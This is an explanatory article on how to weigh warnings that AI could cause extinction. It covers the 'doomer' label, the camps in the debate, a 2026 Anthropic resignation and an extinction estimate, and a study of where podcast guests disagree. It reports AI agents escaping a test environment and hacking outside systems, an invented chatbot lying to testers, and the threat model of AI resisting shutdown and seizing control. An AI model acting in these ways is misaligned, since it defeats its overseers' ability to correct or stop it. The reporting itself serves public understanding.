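# How to judge warnings of AI doom: separating specific risk claims from the arguments and rhetoric behind them

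## What "AI doomer" means and how the dispute grew

"AI doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics have applied it to Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and self-taught theorists, who disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and what to do about it. The dispute started among academics and on internet forums. By the autumn of 2026, it had reached national politics and its vocabulary had entered dictionaries.

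An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future, so it includes a world where everyone survives but machines irrevocably make the decisions. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers often refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can do, but the term's meaning varies. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile history of the movement, lists uses ranging from a nearly omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right.

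Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is when the system doesn't. Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The term p(doom) refers to a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The outcome and time span vary by speaker, and even definitions written for general readers differ. Collins Dictionary added the term in 2026 and, according to KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026), defined it by the collapse of human civilization, which a great many people could survive. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, defines it by the doom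 of the species.

The basic worry starts with the idea that humans dominate other animals because of what human brains can do. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do more, and recursive self-improvement might get them there quickly. Nobody has a proven method for aligning such a system. If its goals conflicted with human needs, it would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and it would be better at this than its opponents. It could harm people without hating them, as builders harm frogs when they drain a marsh. People might notice the problem only after they had lost the power to fix it. Informed people dispute every step of this argument. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, argues that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone builds one in.

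### Where the label comes from

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s it circulated on forums about "peak oil", the point when oil production would start to fall, which members expected to cause society to collapse. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties who had given up. Commentators on climate change then applied the word to people who think it is too late to act.

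Because of that history, the word still suggests fatalism. Oxford University Press put "doomerism" on its shortlist for the 2026 Word of the Year, and the definition in IT-Online's *Slopaganda, microdrama, doomerism, post-literate* (2026) describes a catastrophe that is "inevitable and impossible to prevent". Oxford links the word mainly to AI and climate change and has seen its use rise since 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Oxford’s 2026 Word of the Year shortlist features ‘slopaganda’, ‘doomerism’* (2026). Most AI doomers don't fit this definition, because someone who lobbies for a treaty to stop a catastrophe does not believe it is impossible to prevent.

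Hostile writers apply the label "AI doomer" so widely that it conveys little beyond their disapproval. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023) puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, first on its list of culprits, on the theory that fear of the product helps to sell it. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, places OpenAI nearer a cautious middle and names Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, as the industry's leading doomer. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* applies the label both to activists who want AI development halted and to Anthropic, one of the largest companies developing it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad opinion of the technology, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

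Few people called "AI doomers" accept the label. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist, told TechTarget that no one in AI safety had ever used it as a self-description in Kaplan's hearing, though the same article notes that some people do adopt it. Many would rather call themselves AI safety advocates, the journalist Garrison Lovely writes in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. But critics need a name for the group, and its own names have not lasted. According to Palladium, members first used "AI safety", dropped it when people with smaller worries adopted it, then switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name the same way.

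### How likely, and what to do

Calling someone a "doomer" may be rude, but a stronger complaint is that the word lumps different beliefs together. It can describe someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, someone who thinks it is highly probable but still worth fighting, or someone who thinks it is certain and has given up, which is rare in the AI debate. Evidence that would refute the last view might not weaken the first.

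The label also combines a forecast with a policy, as AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* points out. How likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone should build the technology are partly separate questions, so you can't infer a person's policy views from their p(doom), or the reverse. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%, yet he runs a company that builds frontier AI because he thinks careful developers should be at the front. Someone who put the chance at 2% could consistently want a ban, because 2% is a terrible risk to take with everyone's life.

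Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed replacements that keep the questions apart. For the forecast there are four bands:

| Proposed label | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% |
| AGI-grim | above 80% |

Bensinger offers a second set of terms, including "variabilist" and "eventualist", for views on whether and when to build AGI. None of these terms has caught on, and the probability bands have the same weakness as p(doom), since two people can both be "AGI-wary" while one means extinction this decade and the other means a slow loss of control by 2100. "AI pessimist" is easier to say, but it also includes critics who think AI is harmful and the extinction story is absurd. Describing the belief plainly takes a few more words but avoids most of these problems.

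### Who holds which position

The most pessimistic people in the dispute expect catastrophe unless the world changes course. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, agrees, and both want the development of superintelligence stopped everywhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

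A larger and looser group thinks catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting now. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Amodei and many researchers inside the AI companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete's Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that a large effort would be justified today even if AGI were thirty years away. Critics still often mock the group for believing that AGI is about to arrive. Much of the money for work on these risks comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has turned increasingly toward threats to humanity's long-term future. Opponents often use "doomer" as a nickname for effective altruists, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate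 is confusing* (2026).

Others expect AI to be a "normal technology," a term from a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter in the way electricity did, spreading over decades while institutions adapt, and they reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts. The psychologist Steven Pinker is similarly calm, but for a different reason. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last in the everyday sense of the word, and that at some point the series will pass human level. That reply addresses Pinker's objection about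 definitions, but it leaves open how much power a system above human level would have, and on that question his point about experiment still has force.

A fourth camp puts present harms first. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and others in the field known as AI ethics study biased hiring and face-recognition systems, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the concentration of corporate power. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction from companies' responsibility for what their products do now. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch take long-term risks seriously, but in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* they object to a calculation that multiplies a small probability of extinction, say 1%, by a nearly infinite number of future lives. The product then outweighs any harm to people living today, yet the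 1% is a personal judgment collected in a poll, not an observed frequency. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on future generations. It is weaker against the claim that AI may kill people who are already alive, since that claim matters even if future lives aren't counted.

Accelerationists want faster AI development. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Sacks, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their moral argument, as Prospect summarizes it, is that AI will save lives, so delaying it would mean more deaths. They also argue that regulation would burden small firms and protect large ones, and the more nationalist among them warn that China would overtake a cautious United States. Critics suspect Anthropic of profiting from fear of AI, and several accelerationists likewise stand to profit from faster development.

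These positions do not line up with political parties. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, both demanded restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology.

### From an open letter to the dictionary

Fear of thinking machines goes back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that such machines would probably take control one day. The present dispute began in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. Within days Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that a pause was not enough and that states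 should agree to a worldwide ban and enforce it, if necessary by an airstrike on a rogue data center. Techdirt retold this as a demand that "data centers should be bombed", omitting the treaty and the words "if necessary".

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

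Both sides have since read too much into the sentence. It gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would come about, and proposes no policy beyond making the risk a "priority". People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. It is good evidence that many experts consider the danger worth attention, but no evidence that they consider it likely. Critics at the time suspected the executives of seeking publicity or friendly regulation, and Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions in the companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can deal with present and future risks at once.

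In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People worried about AI also suffered a setback that August, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and Sacks announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Late that year, Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most had pushed back their dates for dangerous systems slightly but were still concerned.

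The mood changed again in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, added an estimate of the chance of extinction. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown, while the US Defense Department posted a slogan against effective altruism. Newspapers began printing glossaries. The Straits Times published *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* to help ordinary citizens confused by phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and by November lexicographers were also recording the debate's vocabulary.

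### Claim, support and rhetoric

Most of these new readers met the argument as a headline or a post, where three things arrive mixed together. The claim is what the speaker asserts. The support is the evidence and argument offered for it. The rhetoric is the wording, images and tone that carry it. Take an invented example, from a newspaper column:

> We are sleepwalking into the furnace. Last month a chatbot lied to the engineers testing it, and by 2040 its descendants will have taken the world from us for good.

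The claim is that AI systems will take permanent control from humanity by 2040. It rests on one test result and an unstated assumption that lying in a test will develop into seizing power. The furnace and the sleepwalking are rhetoric. Removing them doesn't weaken the claim, so finding the imagery silly or frightening is not a reason to reject or accept it. Without the test result, the claim has no support. If genuine, the result supports the modest claim that advanced AI could be dangerous far more than the strong claim that AI catastrophe is likely.

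Dismissals can be separated into claim, rhetoric and support in the same way. Suppose a reader writes in reply that the doomsday cult has cried wolf for twenty years and we are all still here. The claim is that no catastrophe is coming, the cult and the wolf are rhetoric, and the support is humanity's survival so far. That support is weak because the warnings mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, and before then both the columnist and the reader would expect everyone to still be here.

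## Turning a warning into claims that can be checked

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote that both companies were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints nearly all of both texts, which are short enough to examine line by line.

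Coxon and Hubinger made at least half a dozen separate claims, and outsiders can check several of them today. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is fair if you treat the thread as a single warning.

### Sorting the sentences

Coxon's most quoted line, that those building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", is a claim about what people believe. It can be checked against evidence of what AI developers think, some of which arrived within hours. Hubinger publicly agreed, writing "Jacob is correct here", but TRT Haber's Turkish report *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* shows that he was quoting only the post with this line, so his agreement doesn't extend to the rest of the thread. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*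 (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that senior staff worry more than junior ones. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger of the New York Times, describes a staff group chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying".

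This is good evidence that the belief is common at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general, because it comes from a handful of people who chose to reply, not from a survey. Coxon also wrote in his thread that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, which complicates the claim. Even a unanimous survey would show only what developers believe, and they could all be wrong even if they were sincere.

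Other sentences describe present systems. According to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA tras dimisión* (2026), Marks wrote that developers cannot program models to act as they want and that models often misbehave seriously. He gave recent hacks by AI agents as an example. Test results and incident records can confirm or refute these claims. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* mentions one such record, an Anthropic assessment of four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. These cases show that the behavior happens, but checking whether it happens often would also require counting the runs in which it didn't.

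Coxon's charge that neither company "is acting responsibly" also concerns the present. He objects to their taking part in the race at all, and he fears that the pressure to race will force companies to cut corners later. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so looking for a broken rule would not test his charge.

Coxon also forecasts what AI will be able to do, writing that it will "soon" be superhuman, able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power. Nobody can score this forecast, because it gives no date for "soon" and no limit on "anything". A checkable version would name a task and a deadline, such as an AI system breaking into a major bank's network without human help by the end of 2028. Supporting it would take a trend and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Coxon offers the trend,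 saying that progress "is not slowing". Yann LeCun rejects the extrapolation and argues that systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence, as To Vima reported. Hubinger worries most about recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE noted in September 2026 that no lab had announced a working version, although Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development.

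Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate. Anyone can verify that he stated it, but there is no record of past extinctions to test it against, so it has to be supported by an argument about how the catastrophe would happen. His next sentence is far easier to check. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track" to get one. This describes the current state of research on the problem at one company, and he leads that research. Someone could refute it by producing a plan that other specialists accept. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether a plan will be found in time or whether superintelligence will come.

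Coxon's policy demand needs yet another kind of support. He wrote that preventing a global race "may require" measures with serious downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. To judge that, you need evidence about what a ban would achieve, who would obey it and what its downsides would be, as well as a view on how much risk is acceptable. Agreement about the danger doesn't settle these questions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But as the software blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei had published an essay the day before in which he proposed a slower pace and ruled out halting training.

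The thread also includes a comparison, that no other human activity is as dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* countered with greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the state with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Neither side estimated how likely each disaster is or how many people it would kill, and the comparison needs both figures.

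### Five things to fix

Before weighing any of these claims, it helps to write down the outcome, the time span, the conditions, the probability and who asserts it. Hubinger's estimate, together with his follow-up post, supplies nearly all of these. Speaking for himself, he puts the chance that AI will kill every human by about September 2036 at above 10%. The condition comes from the follow-up, where he wrote that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning that earlier AI systems help to build it.

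Conditions are the part that people most often leave out, and they change what a number means. Suppose for simplicity that AI could kill everyone only by way of superintelligence. Then

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives)

Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, puts the overall risk at 10%. So does someone who thinks it has only a 20% chance of arriving by then, but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. A breakthrough in alignment would reassure both, but an unexpected leap in capability would alarm only the second, because the first was already certain that superintelligence would arrive. Hubinger's posts don't give these two probabilities or specify whether the estimate assumes that companies carry on as they are or allows for a slowdown.

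Coxon's most quoted line leaves out more, because "could" gives no probability. His later interviews added some details and changed others. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told The Wall Street Journal things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and describes this as a shortened timeline. But the outcome changed along with the date, from everyone being dead by the end of the decade to losing control of AI, which could happen without everyone dying.

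### What one word can change

"Could" means only that something is possible. Your house could burn down tonight, but it is still sensible to go to bed. "Will" implies a probability close to 100%, and nothing in Hubinger's reply supports that. His "more than 10%" is a minimum, so he might believe the probability is 11% or 60%. If it is 11%, there is an 89% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone in the period.

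Coxon hedged twice when he wrote that people *believe* AI *could* kill everyone. If "believe" is dropped, the line becomes a claim about the technology, which needs technical evidence rather than testimony from staff. Dropping "could" turns it into a claim that AI developers expect to kill everyone, which is more than Coxon or Hubinger wrote.

Swapping one outcome for another is just as misleading. "Really bad" outcomes include extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that most people survive, so the chance of a really bad outcome can't be lower than the chance of extinction. One person could therefore hold both Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly and Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. Marks's statement also covers more than extinction, because it includes the phrase "or similarly bad outcomes", so it doesn't quite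 confirm Coxon's.

Different outcomes also require different evidence. If a critic shows how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, that is a real argument against extinction but a weak one against the claim that people could permanently lose control.

### "Low" risk and a 10% chance of extinction

Soon after the reply, Hubinger clarified in a post that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic had written in its latest Risk Report. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that post, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Coxon likewise told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

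The five-part restatement shows that "low" and "more than 10%" don't contradict each other, because they refer to different systems. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the models the company had by mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It gives a "low" chance that these models will act against people's intentions in ways that lead to catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is about systems that nobody has built yet. It is therefore a mistake to cite the "low" rating as a refutation of Hubinger, or to quote the 10% as a fact about current chatbots.

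The company's wording deserves the same scrutiny as the warning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's explanation that it thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz also notes that the rating covers only intentional harm by misaligned models, not honest mistakes or sloppy code, and that it leaves out future systems except for the ways a misaligned model might corrupt its successors.

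Anthropic uses words such as "low" and "very low" as fixed grades. In June 2026 it corrected the summary of the system card that describes the abilities and risks of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, changing "low" to "very low" to match the body of the text (Anthropic, 2026). Two months earlier, it had narrowed a claim in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after releasing it, adding that certain passages concerned failures like those already found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". A reader of the first version could have mistaken a statement about known faults for reassurance about superintelligence.

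The Risk Report separately rates the danger from automated research, which is the part closest to Hubinger's worry. Anthropic's threshold for concern is "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI began helping, according to SiliconANGLE. The company judged that it had not reached that point but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks" of humans losing control. That is much milder than Hubinger's reply, since it gives no number and mentions loss of control but not deaths.

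Reassuring claims can also be poorly supported. In its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported that rating. This conclusion is about Anthropic's argument and doesn't show that the risk was high.

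### What the headlines changed

Most people learned of these posts from a headline or a summary, so it matters which of the five parts the coverage included. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) usefully includes "could grow," which shows that the danger lies in future systems. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) is accurate but so general that readers could think the danger is job losses.

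Retellings of the warnings distorted the time spans most. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about three or four years away, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which is ten. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* combines Coxon's words with Hubinger's period and puts the result in quotation marks, though neither of them wrote that phrase. The summary attached to paddo's post makes the opposite mistake. It gives Hubinger's figure as "over 10% this decade", which shortens his ten-year forecast and makes it much more alarming, although the post itself quotes him correctly. TRT Haber's headline leaves out both the period and the speaker, so one man's estimate looks like a measured property of AI.

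Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal article, also misattributes a claim. It opens by presenting the warning that AI could kill everyone this decade as Coxon's own view of the technology, but his post was describing what developers believe. Coxon may well believe it too, but a claim about what AI could do needs different evidence from a claim about what developers believe.

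Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was that things are "not clearly on track", which leaves room for doubt. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the phrase correctly, but then drops "clearly" by paraphrasing it as not being on a path to a solution. The computer scientist Cal Newport went much further with a headline announcing that Anthropic had "just threatened to kill billions of people". Hubinger was forecasting something he works to prevent, and a threat requires an intention to do harm.

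Some errors made the warning milder. Scripps News, running a CNN story, reported that Hubinger put the chance at *under* 10%. That reverses the claim, since someone who saw no risk at all could also say "under 10%". Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon had described "some" people in AI as believing it could "threaten human life", a phrase broad enough to cover ordinary dangers such as car accidents.

### Sliding between the modest claim and the strong one

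An argument goes wrong when someone defends the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous and then acts as if they had shown that catastrophe is likely. For example, a speaker might say that AI will probably kill us all. When a listener asks for evidence, the speaker replies that surely a machine smarter than any human might be dangerous. The listener agrees, and the speaker goes back to saying that extinction is probable. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey, after a type of castle whose defenders lived in a comfortable courtyard (the bailey) and ran to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

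Readers can make this slide themselves when they add up endorsements, even if no speaker is dishonest. In the summer of 2026, nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter, by Scripps News's count. The letter, which Jack Clark reproduced, warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. This is a modest claim, and it would be a mistake to count everyone who signed it as supporting Hubinger's 10% estimate. The same goes for Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards center. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, lists him among Coxon's supporters, but Christiano reported seeing a "meaningful risk", and someone who put the risk at 2% might say that too.

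Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute the strong claim and treat the modest one as refuted too. Sometimes they don't address even the strong claim. Harici reported that unnamed commenters replied to Coxon that a text predictor "achieving consciousness" will not wipe out humanity. Coxon had written about systems that hack and acquire resources, which a program can do without being conscious.

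LeCun's objection, that language models can never rival human intelligence, is much better. If he is right, Coxon's forecast loses its main support and Hubinger's 10% should fall sharply. But companies might still build superintelligence by some other method, and agents well below human level have already broken into other companies' computers. His argument would therefore defeat a forecast about language models, but not the broader claim that advanced AI could be dangerous.

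A rebuttal can also fail by showing only that extinction is unlikely. An 11% chance is unlikely, but it is still consistent with Hubinger's claim. Refuting that claim would take an argument that the chance is below 10%, which is harder to make than an argument that it is below 50%.

Writing the claim down before looking at the evidence, and refusing to let either side edit it afterwards, prevents most of this. Here are the main claims from the posts and replies in that form:

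| Claim | Who asserts it | Outcome | Time span | Conditions | Probability | What would test it, and can anyone check now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe AI could kill everyone | Coxon; Hubinger and Marks largely agree | Extinction | End of the decade | Not stated | "Could" | Staff surveys and messages; yes, in part |
| Present models often misbehave seriously | Marks | Harmful acts such as hacking | Now | Current models | "Often" | Incident counts set against total use; yes |
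| Present models pose low risk | Hubinger, citing Anthropic | Catastrophic harm | Now | Current models | "Low" | Tests, incident records and outside reviews; yes, in part |
| AI will be superhuman and gain real power | Coxon | AI that can "hack anything" and acquire resources | "Soon" | Progress continues | "Will" | Capability trends; only the trend so far |
| AI will kill all humans | Hubinger, personally | Extinction | To about September 2036 | Mainly superintelligence from recursive self-improvement; policy not stated | Above 10% | Arguments for each step; not directly |
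| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | No solution in hand | Now | Applies to Anthropic | Stated as fact | A plan that other specialists accept would refute it; yes |
| A temporary ban may be necessary | Coxon | No global race | Not stated | Current efforts fall short | "May" | Evidence on a ban's effects and costs, plus a judgment about acceptable risk; in part |

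## Setting out the argument and finding where people disagree

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is only as credible as the argument behind it. The practical way to judge such an argument is to list its premises, the statements it needs to reach its conclusion, and ask which of them you doubt.

The invented newspaper column argues from a chatbot that lied in a test to a permanent AI takeover by 2040, but it states only one premise. We can find the others by supposing that this premise is true and the conclusion is false, then asking how that could happen. The chatbot may have made an innocent mistake. Later training may remove the habit. Companies may never build anything strong enough to take over, or someone may notice the problem and shut the system down. The columnist needs an unstated premise to rule out each of these possibilities.

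| Premise | Stated? | Type | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot told its testers something false last month | Yes | Present fact | The test logs |
| This counts as lying and not as a mistake | Only through the word "lied" | Definition | Agreement on what "lying" means for a machine, then the logs |
| Further training will leave the tendency to deceive in place | No | Causal belief | Experiments that train models further and test them again |
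| By 2040 companies will have built AI that can overpower governments | No | Forecast | Time; until then, trends and the forecasters' track records |
| At least one such AI will use that power, and nobody will stop it | No | Causal belief | Experiments on weaker systems, in part |
| Losing control permanently would be a disaster | No | Value | No observation; only argument about what matters |

The forecast works without the last premise, but the warning doesn't.

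The five types come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an analysis of public arguments about AI. A definition sets what a word covers. Present facts are claims about how things are or have been, and forecasts are claims about what will happen. A causal belief is a claim that one thing produces or prevents another, and a value is a judgment that something is good or bad. Labeling them is useful because each type calls for a different remedy. Two people who mean different things by "lying" need to explain what they each mean, and more lab tests won't help them. People who want different futures can bargain or try to persuade each other, but evidence alone won't resolve their disagreement.

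The best way to fill in a missing premise is to use the weakest claim that still supports the conclusion. The columnist's argument needs only one deceptive AI to seize power, so a critic who refutes "all AIs will want to rule us" has refuted a stronger claim than the argument requires.

Dismissals of AI doom have unstated premises too. Marc Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, has argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the case for existential risk offers no testable hypotheses. Koçak and colleagues supply his missing premise, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. Someone who thinks more capable species routinely displace less capable ones will reject that premise, and repeating the maxim won't persuade them.

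### What podcast guests disagree about

Andreessen was speaking on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Koçak and colleagues used nearly all of its first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then listed the guest's conclusions and premises from an agreed summary. At each stage, a third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two results and made the final decision.

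This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. Guests left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They left out about 9% of their factual premises, but about 42% of their value premises and 40% of their definitions, presumably because the values and definitions seemed too obvious to mention.

For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these as pairs that one person could not consistently hold. The researchers then used the models to find the premises that clashed and to separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

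| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the paired arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5% |

The two columns would match if guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise. Instead, forecasts' share of the disagreements is more than twice their share of the premises, while present facts' share of the disagreements is about half their share of the premises. Optimists and pessimists on this podcast mostly accept the same facts about current AI and seldom disagree about what they want, but they disagree about what will happen and about cause and effect. Another alarming test result is therefore unlikely to settle much between them unless it comes with a reason to think the behavior will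 develop into something worse.

The pattern varies between arguments about AI. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements. On AI companions, values and definitions came up more often than their share of premises would predict, because guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. However, the sample for AI companions was too small to rule out chance.

Two doctoral students checked how well the models extracted arguments. They worked through 30 of the summaries themselves, then read what the models had extracted from them, and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. With an earlier version, at least one of the students had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. This is good evidence that the models could extract an argument from a summary. But the same system of models produced the summaries, and the students did not check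 the later stage that the table's percentages depend on, in which the models decided which premises clashed and classified each clash by type.

One host also chose all the guests, so they may not represent experts in general. The reasons they gave may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues chose not to judge whether any premise was true, so the results show where the two sides disagree but not which side is right.

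### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of their pairs sets Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence. The two appeared in separate episodes and were not answering each other.

LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He thinks engineers will first build something as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, as they made turbojets safe through decades of refinement. Many groups will be building AI at once, he argues, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He adds that people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

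Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. The unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He also argues that mathematical verification never reaches certainty, that a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody is looking, and that there is no second chance after extinction. He concludes that the control problem has no permanent solution.

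The models found seven clashes between these arguments and traced them to three roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems contain rogue ones before the damage is irreversible? (causal belief)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that nobody can recover from? (present fact)

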